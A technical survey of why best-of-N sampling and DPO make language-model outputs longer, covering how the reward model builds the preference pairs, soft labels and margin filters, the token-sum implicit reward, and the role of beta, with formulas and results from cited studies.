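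Gui and colleagues found that BoN with N = 8 achieved a high win rate on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues while barely changing average length. They attribute this to their proof that BoN gives nearly the best possible win rate for a given KL divergence from the reference policy. But that result limits only the distribution's total movement, so much of the movement can still go into longer answers if the reward model strongly favours length. The formula would predict the small change in their experiment if the correlation were low or the samples were similar in length.

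There is more data on how N affects formatting, which is a parallel case to length. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-it and selected among them with four reward models. With all four, the share of selected answers that contained bold text or lists increased with N. For a reward model trained on data that favoured both, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are moderate, as one would expect when selecting among existing answers.

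### Training a model on its own best-of-N outputs

BoN generates N answers for every request, which takes a lot of compute. Several methods therefore train a language model to produce similar results with a single answer. BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, trains on the best and worst of N samples. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* fine-tunes the model to minimise the backward KL divergence to the BoN distribution, and *BOND* combines the backward and forward KL divergences.

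Training on the selected responses builds the effect of selection into the model's weights, so the length is no longer limited by a pool of samples, as is also the case with DPO. The effect carries over to prompts outside the training set, and a developer can sample from the trained model, select again and train again.

If the model imitates BoN perfectly, each of its answers is equivalent to the best of N original samples, so the best of N new answers is equivalent to the best of N² original ones. After k rounds of imitation, the model matches best-of-N^k. Two rounds with N = 8 are equivalent to best-of-64, and five rounds to best-of-32,768.

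The table applies this to the worked example. The third column assumes perfect imitation, so each round also narrows the spread of scores and leaves less variation for the next round to select from. The fourth column assumes that training raises the average length but leaves σ and ρ unchanged, so every round adds another 34 tokens.

| Rounds with N = 8 | Equivalent BoN under perfect imitation | Extra tokens, perfect imitation | Extra tokens, σ and ρ unchanged |
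|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-8 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | Best-of-64 | 56 | 68 |
| 3 | Best-of-512 | 73 | 103 |
| 5 | Best-of-32,768 | 99 | 171 |

Real training may not follow either pattern. Measurements on the original reference policy go out of date as soon as the weights change, so a developer should measure σ and ρ again after each round. The developer should also check quality each time, because even with no more than eight samples per draw, training could exceed the hacking threshold after a few rounds.

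After one round of training, Gui and colleagues' model stayed close to BoN in both win rate and length. Repeated updates, as in reinforcement learning, can increase length much more. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using the average score of five reward models as the reward. The summaries roughly doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

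In the worked example, BoN would need around 10¹⁶ samples per prompt to double the average length. Gao and colleagues describe BoN as searching very close to the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

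## Building DPO training pairs with a reward model

A reward model affects DPO only through the training pairs. It determines which answer in each pair is preferred ("chosen") and which is rejected. If the developer samples many answers to each prompt, the reward model also determines which two form the pair. The developer can therefore check the pairs for the reward model's length bias before training starts.

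### Relabelling old pairs or sampling new ones

The option that takes the least compute is to replace the labels in an existing preference dataset with the reward model's. These pairs are usually off-policy, meaning that other models wrote the answers. Zhao and colleagues built their DPO data this way. Relabelling can add length only by marking the longer answer as chosen more often than the original labels did.

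A reward model can favour the longer answer more often than the recorded preferences do. In testing, the reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with 81% of the recorded preferences for a longer answer, but only 57% of those for a shorter one. The recorded preference favoured the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so this model's labels would favour it in about 65% (0.58 × 0.81 + 0.42 × 0.43). For the reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figure is 69%. If the two answers in every pair differed by 100 tokens, going from 58% to 65% would make chosen answers 30 tokens longer than rejected ones on average, instead of 16.

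The alternative is to sample K answers to each prompt from the current model and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. The formula for best-of-N sampling extends to this case. The best of K answers scores e_K standard deviations above the prompt's average, and the worst scores equally far below it, so

expected length gap = 2 · ρ · σ · e_K

In the earlier example, answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and the correlation between score and length is 0.3. For two random answers, e₂ is 0.564 and the gap is 2 × 0.3 × 80 × 0.564, or 27 tokens. For the best and worst of five, e₅ is 1.163 and the gap is 56 tokens, with chosen answers averaging 228 tokens and rejected ones 172. The last column of the table follows from the same assumption that score and length are jointly normal.

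| Pair | Expected length gap (tokens) | Pairs in which the longer answer is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 27 | 60% |
| Best and worst of 4 | 49 | 67% |
| Best and worst of 5 | 56 | 69% |
| Best and worst of 8 | 68 | 73% |
| Best and worst of 16 | 85 | 78% |

Pairing the best of five responses with a random one of the other four is a compromise, with a length gap of 35 tokens. Pairing the best with the worst strengthens the quality signal as well as the length signal, because labels are more reliable when the gap in score is larger.

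Gaps in real data can be much larger. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, sampled 16 answers per prompt and scored them with the implicit reward of a model that had already been through DPO. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Dividing this gap by 2 · e₁₆ (3.53) gives a ρσ of 292 characters, so even pairs drawn at random would have had a gap of about 330 characters. When they adjusted the labels for length, which brought the average gap to −21 characters, the trained model's outputs averaged 2,109 characters instead of 2,570.

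The formula can fail here for the same reasons as in best-of-N sampling, but here the length of the rejected answer also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that their reward model's score rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. With such a reward model, the chosen answer need not be especially long, but the rejected one will often be very short. The pairs can therefore have a large length gap even if best-of-N sampling with the same reward model adds little length.

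In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of existing answers, relabelled by a reward model, with pairs sampled from the model being trained. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 60,000 pairs for prompts from UltraFeedback, ranking the answers with PairRM, a model that compares answers two at a time. The trained model's outputs averaged 1,623 characters when the pairs came from UltraFeedback's existing answers, and 2,198, or 35% more, when they were the best and worst of the model's own samples. Using GPT-4's labels for the existing answers instead of PairRM's made little difference to length, giving an average of 1,664 characters.

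Sampled pairs also improved quality. The raw win rate rose from 16.4% to 25.2% and the length-controlled win rate from 20.8% to 23.7%, so controlling for length removed about two thirds of the apparent gain.

### Hard labels, margin filters and soft labels

A hard label records only which answer scored higher, so a narrow win due to length counts as much as a clear win on quality.

Narrow wins are more likely when both answers are sampled from the same model, because the answers resemble each other. Shen and colleagues found that the similarity in meaning between chosen and rejected answers averaged 0.86 for Mistral's own samples and 0.64 for UltraFeedback's answers. They suspect that DPO outputs become longer and less informative partly because the model has to separate near-identical answers, though they did not isolate this cause.

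A margin filter drops pairs whose scores are too close. Another remedy is a soft label, which keeps every pair but replaces the certain preference with a probability p = σ(score gap):

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the implicit reward of the higher-scoring answer minus that of the lower-scoring one. Training pushes on each pair with strength p − σ(Δ). With a soft label, this strength reaches zero when Δ equals the score gap, but with a hard label p is 1, so it never reaches zero. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the strength is 0.5 for a hard label. For a soft label it is 0.12 when the score gap is 0.5 and 0.49 when the gap is 5.

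Both remedies work well if length produces small differences in reward and quality produces large ones, but they can backfire if the length bias is strong. Suppose the longer answer is clearly better in a quarter of the pairs, the shorter in another quarter, and the rest are equal in quality. A clear difference in quality is worth three points. The table compares a reward model that adds 0.5 points for the longer answer with one that adds 2.

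| | Length adds 0.5 points | Length adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer better (25% of pairs) | Longer leads by 3.5 | Longer leads by 5 |
| Shorter answer better (25%) | Shorter leads by 2.5 | Shorter leads by 1 |
| Equal quality (50%) | Longer leads by 0.5 | Longer leads by 2 |
| **Preference for the longer answer:** | | |
| Hard labels | 75% | 75% |
| Hard labels, leads under 1.5 dropped | 50% | 100% |
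| Soft labels (average probability) | 57% | 76% |

With the weak bias, the filter removes exactly the pairs decided by length alone. With the strong bias, it removes the pairs in which a better short answer narrowly won, and the longer answer wins in every remaining pair. Soft labels help with the weak bias but make almost no difference with the strong one. Hard labels are identical in both cases, so a developer can't use them to tell whether a filter will help.

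The jointly normal example behaves like the strong-bias case. Among randomly drawn pairs, dropping those whose scores differ by less than one standard deviation removes about half and raises the expected length gap from 27 tokens to 44.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with real data in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*. They trained small reward models on separate aspects of quality and kept the 30% of UltraFeedback pairs whose estimated score gaps agreed most strongly with the label. Llama-3.1-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.1% after DPO on this subset, compared with 21.1% after DPO on all the pairs. The reward models included a correction for length, without which length bias skewed the selection and the results got worse.

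Soft labels also depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves the hard labels unchanged but pulls the soft labels towards 50%. A developer should check on held-out preferences that answers with a one-point lead win about 73% of the time.

### Training in rounds

Sampled pairs go out of date as the model changes, so developers often sample, score and train again with the updated model. If the first round lengthens the outputs, developers build the second round's pairs from longer candidates.

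The expected length gap between chosen and rejected answers depends on the spread of lengths and the correlation between length and reward, so a higher average length does not by itself widen it. But longer answers often vary more in length. If each round makes answers 20% longer and the spread grows in proportion, the expected gap for the best and worst of five rises from 56 tokens to 67 in the second round and 80 in the third. Many developers also replace the reference policy with the latest model after each round. β then limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total.

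In an early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score them itself. They then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and discarded ties. Average output length grew by 42% in the first round of DPO and by 64% in the second. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo also rose, from 9.9% to 20.4%, but this measure did not control for length.

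*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round used existing answers, and later rounds used two new samples per prompt. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) returned to having the model score its own answers. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with seven samples per prompt, and favoured shorter answers when scores were close. The table gives average output lengths on AlpacaEval prompts, in characters.

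| Experiment | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues, no length penalty | 1,376 | 2,058 | not listed | about 5,600 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, length penalty from round 2 | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 | – |
| *Meta-Rewarding*, length rule in every round | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |
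| *Meta-Rewarding*, no length rule in round 4 | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,212 |

Liu and colleagues paired responses at random, which gives the smallest expected length gap, yet their outputs grew the most. A small gap in each round can therefore still lead to large growth overall. They also tried values of β as low as 0.01, which let the model change a lot in each round. Much of the added length came from exploiting the reward model, since training with a length penalty produced outputs less than half as long with a higher length-controlled win rate (50.5% compared with 45.5%). The longest answers contained meaningless repetition.

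The last two rows are a cleaner test because both versions of the fourth round started from the same model. Without the rule, outputs grew by 7% in a single round, far less than in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The starting model may be part of the reason. Shen and colleagues ran repeated rounds of ordinary DPO on several models and found that stronger models generally had fewer length problems, though two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct had severe ones.

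### Checks before training

A developer can measure the length signal in the pairs before running DPO. The basic figures are the mean length gap between chosen and rejected answers and the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen. Either figure can be misleading on its own. For example, if the chosen answer is 30 tokens longer in 70% of pairs and 70 tokens shorter in the rest, the mean gap is zero even though the longer answer is chosen in most pairs.

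Longer answers are sometimes better, so both figures need a baseline, such as people's labels for a sample of the same pairs. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the rise from 58% to an estimated 65% or 69% after relabelling suggests that the reward model favours longer answers by an extra 7 or 11 percentage points. The recorded preferences may themselves be biased towards longer answers, which would make these figures too low.

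The developer should then split both figures by type of prompt. Suppose the chosen answers are 60 tokens longer on requests for explanations and 60 tokens shorter on factual questions. With equal numbers of each, the overall gap is zero, but DPO can still train the model to write longer explanations.

Length growth varies with the prompts. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026), DPO lengthened Qwen3-8B's outputs by 49% on a benchmark of difficult Russian prompts, from 1,388 tokens to 2,064, and by 25% on requests from the company's own applications, from 308 tokens to 384.

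It also helps to compare the length of the chosen answers with the length of the model's current answers. Off-policy answers may be much shorter than the model's own, and DPO can shorten output. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), ordinary DPO shortened an SFT model's answers from 1,254 tokens to 921 while raising its win rate from 10% to 39%. If training runs in rounds, the developer should repeat all these checks on each new set of pairs.

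Balanced pairs do not guarantee stable output length. When Tsymboi and colleagues rebalanced their DPO data to favour shorter chosen answers, the average answer length on the Russian benchmark fell only from 2,064 tokens to 2,010. Park and colleagues found that a DPO model's implicit reward can have almost no length bias on the training pairs but a strong one on the answers the model later generates.

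## Why DPO outputs grow longer than the training data

In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on these pairs with DPO, and the model's answers were about twice as long as either average. The same happened with Reddit summaries, where the averages were 37.9 and 35.2 tokens. The 3.9-token gap in the dialogue data looks too small to matter, since the standard deviation of answer length was about 74.

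The growth varies a lot between experiments. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that DPO lengthened the answers of Tulu2-13B from 262 to 372 tokens but left those of Llama3-8B-Instruct almost unchanged (421 and 422). They attribute the lack of growth to Llama3's earlier training, which already included RLHF and DPO. That can't be the whole explanation, because in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on the same dataset, UltraFeedback, and its answers to AlpacaEval prompts grew from 326 to 393 tokens. Across their six models, growth ranged from 8% to 41%.

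Researchers have proposed three explanations. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which may give long answers too much influence on training. The model may extend a weak preference for length to answers far longer than any it was trained on. Hard labels may also make β less effective at keeping the model close to the reference model. But some growth would occur even if DPO worked as designed.

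### How much growth the objective predicts

DPO trains the model towards the KL-regularised solution rather than towards copying the preferred answers. This solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). At β = 0.1, a reward lead of just 0.1 points multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.7.

Suppose each extra token adds c points of reward, and both answers in a pair are independent draws from the reference policy. If c is small, chosen answers are longer than rejected ones by about c times the variance of length. The KL-regularised solution lengthens answers by about c/β times the same variance. Combining the two gives

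expected rise in length ≈ (length gap in the pairs) / β

For the Reddit summaries, the gap of 2.7 tokens predicts 27 extra tokens at β = 0.1. Lu and colleagues' DPO model, also built on Pythia-2.8B, wrote summaries of 54 tokens on average, 16 more than the preferred summaries in the data.

The formula gives 39 extra tokens for the dialogues, but this is too low because their lengths have a long right tail. A better approximation assumes that the model has the same chance of stopping after every token. With an average of 80 tokens, this gives a median of about 55 and a standard deviation of 80, close to the 57 and 74 that Park and colleagues list for the preferred answers. The 3.9-token gap then implies a reward of about 0.07 points per 100 tokens, so an answer 100 tokens longer would win only 52% of the time. The table shows how this preference changes an 80-token average.

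| β | Average length at the KL-regularised solution |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 tokens |
| 0.1 | 180 tokens |
| 0.05 | No finite average |

At β = 0.05, the reward factor grows faster with length than the reference probability shrinks, so the sum Z(x) is infinite. Malladi (2024) points out more generally in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that Z(x) may not exist unless something limits answer length or the reward falls as answers get longer. No model produces an infinite answer, but it can put a tiny probability on each of a vast number of very long ones, and together these can make up much of the total probability.

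DPO should therefore about double output length at β = 0.1 if the labels contain a weak preference for length. The calculation assumes that this preference continues at the same rate for answers of any length, although the pairs contain little evidence about very long ones. It also assumes that the length gap in the pairs reflects a preference for length itself.

The source of the preference labels also affects output length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared a DPO model trained on GPT-4o's preferences with one trained on labels based only on the size of the model that wrote each answer. The GPT-4o labels led to outputs about 200 characters longer, which the paper attributes to GPT-4o's bias towards longer answers.

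### Summing over tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β Σ_t log(π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t))

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Lu and colleagues argue that the implicit reward is too high for long chosen answers and too low for short ones, because it sums one term per token, and that training therefore favours long answers.

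The direction of this effect depends on the signs of the terms. The table compares two pairs. In the first, the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. In the second, the lengths are reversed. In both pairs, β is 0.1 and the chosen answer leads by 0.05 nats per token. As before, the training push on a pair has strength 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward.

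| Nats per token (chosen, rejected) | Lead and push, longer answer chosen | Lead and push, shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10, +0.05 | 1.5, push 0.18 | 0, push 0.50 |
| +0.025, −0.025 | 0.75, push 0.32 | 0.75, push 0.32 |
| −0.05, −0.10 | 0, push 0.50 | 1.5, push 0.18 |

In the first row, the longer chosen answer gets an inflated lead, as Lu and colleagues describe. But a large lead shrinks the gradient, so training gives more weight to the pair with the shorter chosen answer. In the last row, both answers have become less likely, and the gradient is larger when the longer answer is chosen.

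The last row may be closer to real training, because DPO often lowers the probability of both answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain that developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first, so moving away from that policy tends to make those answers less likely. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plotted the DPO loss on 1,000 random pairs and found that it was larger when the chosen answer was longer. This fits the last row and supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion, but not their account of inflated rewards.

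Liu and colleagues offer a different derivation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each answer and find that the sizes of the two derivatives have the ratio

|∂L/∂π_θ(y_w|x)| / |∂L/∂π_θ(y_l|x)| = π_θ(y_l|x) / π_θ(y_w|x)

A longer answer usually has a much lower probability than a shorter one. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a 20-token chosen answer would be 1,024 times less likely than a 10-token rejected one, and the loss would be 1,024 times more sensitive to the chosen answer's probability than to the rejected answer's. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that DPO favours long chosen answers.

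The ratio is correct, but it doesn't establish a bias. Training changes the model's parameters, and a given change in an answer's log-probability changes its probability in proportion to how likely it already is. This proportionality cancels the factor of 1,024 exactly. The gradient that Lu and colleagues give weights the two answers' log-probabilities equally. A longer answer still contributes more tokens to each update.

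Lu and colleagues tested the effect by training Tulu2-13B on two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 27,000 pairs. The chosen answer was always longer in the first subset and always shorter in the second. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 51.0% after DPO on the first subset and 40.6% after DPO on the second. The second model scored 6% on a test of following instructions. When they changed the loss to compare equal numbers of tokens from both answers (a method called SamPO), average accuracy on the second subset rose to 49.7%.

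The data stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the change in the loss. This result shows that summing over tokens can badly distort training when chosen answers are short, but the benchmarks measured accuracy, not length.

If summing were the main cause of length growth, SamPO should remove most of it. In Liu and colleagues' six settings, it removed between 9% and 59% of the growth on AlpacaEval prompts. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports more growth with SamPO than with DPO on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by people. DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 in an 8-billion-parameter one, and the growth with SamPO was 38% and 7% larger, respectively. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, summaries averaged 70 tokens with SamPO and 54 with DPO.

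Some developers have accepted the argument anyway. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, replaces the sum with the average per token, on the grounds that the sum partly rewards length. It sets β to 5, which is equivalent to 0.05 in the ordinary loss for a 100-token answer.

### Extrapolation beyond the training answers

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward. It had little or no length bias on the training pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained models had written.

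Lamparth and colleagues describe length bias outside the training distribution as a structural weakness of DPO and similar methods. They report that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in 11 of the 12 settings where Park and colleagues used an explicit length penalty.

Part of the correlation comes from the measurement itself. When a model scores its own outputs, the average log-ratio per token can't be negative, because it is the KL divergence at that position. If it is 0.05 nats, the log-ratio adds up to an average of 5 nats over a 100-token answer and 15 over a 300-token answer, even if training changed only the choice of words. On text from the reference policy, the average log-ratio is zero or negative. Some difference between the two sets of answers would therefore appear even without a learned preference for length.

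An experiment in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers repeated the test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four training methods. They measured each answer's length relative to reference answers to the same prompt, to control for differences between prompts.

| Method | How it uses the reward model | Implicit reward rises with length? |
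|---|---|---|
| DPO | Hard labels, sum over tokens | Yes |
| SimPO | Hard labels, average over tokens | Yes, about as steeply |
| REBEL | Difference between two scores, sum over tokens | Much less |
| QRPO | Rank of each score among reference answers, sum over tokens | Much less |

Models trained with SimPO wrote shorter answers than those trained with DPO, but SimPO's implicit reward rose just as steeply with length, even though it averages over tokens instead of summing. REBEL and QRPO sum over tokens, and their implicit rewards showed no clear trend with length. Summing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the implicit reward to rise with length.

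Matrenok and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the difference in length. All four methods used the same reward model, which its developers had trained to counteract length bias. REBEL and QRPO learn from its scores, whereas DPO and SimPO learn only which answer scored higher. This remains a conjecture because Matrenok and colleagues compared the best model from each method, and those models could differ in β, learning rate and training data.

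Decoding experiments provide separate evidence of extrapolation. Beam search builds an answer by keeping several of the most likely partial answers at each step. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment on Reddit summaries in which output length rose sharply once the search kept more than five partial answers. The model didn't change, so its probabilities must already have favoured some very long answers. The same thing happened with PPO, so the effect isn't unique to DPO.

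### Why the loss leaves unseen answers free

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the DPO loss can have infinitely many minima, some of which place high probability on answers absent from the training data. The loss depends only on differences between the two answers in each training pair, and these pairs cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers.

Their simplest example has three possible answers and two conflicting labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. The model can therefore minimise the loss by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each almost nothing and putting nearly all the probability on y₃, which was never in the data. Similarly, pairs of 80-token answers don't directly limit the probability of a 400-token answer.

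They also trained a small neural network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. DPO and two related losses moved substantial probability to paths outside its training data, although the results varied between runs. All the paths had the same number of steps, so the experiment can't show whether probability shifts to longer answers.

The drift towards longer outputs must come from how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues cite research showing that DPO and similar methods prioritise features that are simple and common in the data, and length is both. A network that learns a slight preference for 80 tokens over 76 can easily extend it to 160. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports more generally that implicit reward models often generalise worse than separately trained ones.

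When a developer uses a reward model to label the pairs, that model may score answers lower once they pass a certain length, but DPO learns this only if the pairs include such answers. If they don't, the trained model could write longer answers that the reward model would score poorly.

### Hard labels and the weak hold of β

With hard labels, the gradient never reaches zero, so the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers can keep growing. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can match that preference only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

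People rarely all prefer the same answer, but a small dataset can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people would prefer one answer to another but the pair is labelled only once, the winner has a 100% win rate in the data. The optimal policy for that data gives the losing answer zero probability, as it would if everyone agreed.

Ordinary RLHF is less prone to this because the reward model doesn't fit the labels perfectly, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Using a reward model to label the pairs doesn't restore the protection if the developer converts its finite scores into hard labels. Soft labels keep the protection because they set a finite target.

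In practice, training stops long before the optimum, so β still matters. Reaching the same implicit reward margin between the preferred and rejected answers takes a difference in log-ratios ten times as large at β = 0.05 as at β = 0.5. This helps explain why the models Park and colleagues trained gave longer answers as β fell.

Rafailov and colleagues tested β's hold on the model by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used seven values of β and three losses:

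- DPO keeps pushing at any lead.
- IPO, the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, uses a squared error that is lowest at a lead of exactly one point.
- SLiC uses a loss that falls to zero at a lead of one point and stays there.

The final KL divergence depended clearly on β under all three losses, so β still has an effect with hard labels. At the same β, IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than the other two losses. It was also less prone to over-optimisation, in which the win rate falls as the model moves further from the reference policy, and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

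IPO's results support Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument, but SLiC's fit it less well. SLiC also stops increasing the lead once it reaches one point, yet it performed much like DPO. This may be because IPO reduces the lead when it exceeds one point, while SLiC doesn't correct it. The comparison was based on KL divergence and win rates, so it doesn't establish that IPO would keep answers shorter.

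Rafailov and colleagues suggest another way a small β could encourage extrapolation. They treat each token as a decision whose value includes the estimated value of everything that could follow. With a large β, this estimate is close to an average over the possible continuations, weighted by the reference policy, while with a small β it is close to the value of the best continuation.

Suppose the reference policy gives one continuation a probability of 1%, and the model wrongly assigns it a value of 1 and assigns all the others 0. The combined estimate is 0.03 at β = 0.5, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.77 at β = 0.05. A single overvalued continuation can therefore dominate the estimate when β is small. If the model overvalues continuing and undervalues stopping, its answers will get longer. No experiment has isolated this effect on length.

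### Most of the growth comes early

Park and colleagues tracked a DPO run at β = 0.1 on the dialogue data for two epochs. Within the first 10% of the first epoch, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The win rate peaked at that point, but length and KL divergence kept rising.

The paper attributes the early peak to its judge, GPT-4, which favours longer answers. On this view, the model quickly raises its win rate as far as length allows, then fails to learn subtler aspects of quality. A second run with a length penalty supports this explanation. Its answers barely lengthened at first, and its win rate improved throughout training. By the end, it had a higher win rate than the ordinary run, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

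A simple feature that the model learns quickly and applies everywhere fits the early growth in length better than hard labels do. The dialogue dataset has about 161,000 pairs, and the model's answers had nearly doubled in length by the time it had seen roughly 16,000 pairs, once each. The argument about hard labels requires the model to drive individual rejected answers towards zero probability, and it had not had time to do that. Hard labels may explain the later growth, since nothing in the loss stopped it.

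The early peak appears in more than one dataset. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on summaries, models with looser KL constraints did best after about 25% of an epoch and then got worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise found that DPO did worse when trained on the full dataset than when stopped after 100,000 samples. It suggested overfitting to the training prompts as a possible cause but didn't test this. It measured quality with a separate reward model treated as the true standard, so GPT-4's preference for long answers can't explain this decline.

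### Model size and the KL budget

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the implicit reward depends on length in models of different sizes. They sampled answers to new prompts from each DPO model at several points in training and fitted a straight line to the log-ratio against answer length. Length explained much more of the variance in the log-ratio for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more when the KL budget was small, so that the model had stayed close to the reference policy.

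The second result seems to contradict the effect of β. A large β keeps the KL divergence small, yet it produces shorter answers. The explanation is that the *share* of variance due to length can fall while the effect of length grows. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens:

| | Large β | Small β |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in log-ratio per token | 0.02 nats | 0.06 nats |
| Spread due to length | 1 nat | 3 nats |
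| Spread due to everything else | 1 nat | 6 nats |
| Share of variance explained by length | 50% | 20% |

With the small β, length has three times the effect on the log-ratio and other features have six times the effect, so answers grow more even though length accounts for a smaller share. Rafailov and colleagues propose that a model relies first on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or must stay close to the reference policy. This agrees with what happened during training, when length nearly doubled while the model was still relatively close to the reference policy.

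A model can move further from the reference policy without writing longer answers. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL divergence and length. Models trained with a length penalty at low β wrote answers about as long as those trained without one at β = 0.5, despite having moved further from the reference policy. The penalised models' win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries.

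More recent results partly confirm the effect of model size. In *BA-DPO*, the smaller model's answers grew by 28 tokens more than the larger one's. Liu and colleagues argue that capability matters more than the number of parameters. Their correction, LD-DPO, discounts the extra tokens of the longer answer, and they estimate each model's length sensitivity from the discount that gives the best results. On a scale from 0 to 1, sensitivity was 0.7 for Llama2-13B-Chat and 0.5 for the smaller but more capable Llama3-8B-Instruct.

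This estimate predicts actual growth poorly. DPO lengthened Llama2-13B-Chat's answers by only 8%, compared with 21% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Llama2's answers already averaged 452 tokens before DPO, compared with 326 for Llama3's, so they may have had less room to grow.

DPO also exploits features other than length. When Rafailov and colleagues added Park and colleagues' length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its win rate still fell once the model moved too far from the reference policy. With a small KL budget, the penalised model did worse than the unpenalised one.

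## Comparing best-of-N and DPO at equal optimisation strength

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, DPO answers were 106 tokens longer than best-of-8 answers chosen with the same reward model. We can attribute that gap to the methods themselves only if both runs optimised equally hard. We can't tell whether they did from the settings N = 8 and β = 0.1, because N and β aren't on a common scale.

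N determines how far best-of-N moves the output. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-8 returns an answer that scores on average 1.42 standard deviations above the prompt's mean, whatever units the reward model uses. β sets the KL penalty in points of reward, so its effect depends on those units. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of s points, the KL-regularised solution raises the average score by s/β standard deviations. With β = 0.1, that is one standard deviation when s is 0.1 and ten when s is 1.

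DPO with hard labels never uses the size of the scores, so even this conversion fails. How far a run moves the policy depends on the consistency of the labels, the learning rate and the length of training. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β also affects the speed of training. If g is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to g has size β · σ(−βg). This starts at β/2, so a smaller β makes the first updates proportionally smaller.

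Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and with a very small β the model barely moved. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide this effect. The KL divergence peaked at a β far below common settings such as 0.1, where a smaller β still usually moves the model further. Training loss does not show how far the model has moved, since runs with nearly identical loss curves differed several-fold in KL divergence.

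N and β convert exactly in one special case. Gui and colleagues treat BoN and the KL-regularised solution as reweightings of the same reference policy. BoN reweights each answer by N · Q^(N−1), where Q is again the share of answers that score lower. The KL-regularised solution gives the same factor if the reward is log Q and β is 1/(N − 1). For best-of-8, β is 1/7. Ordinary reward models don't output log Q, so the conversion doesn't help a developer choose β for a DPO run.

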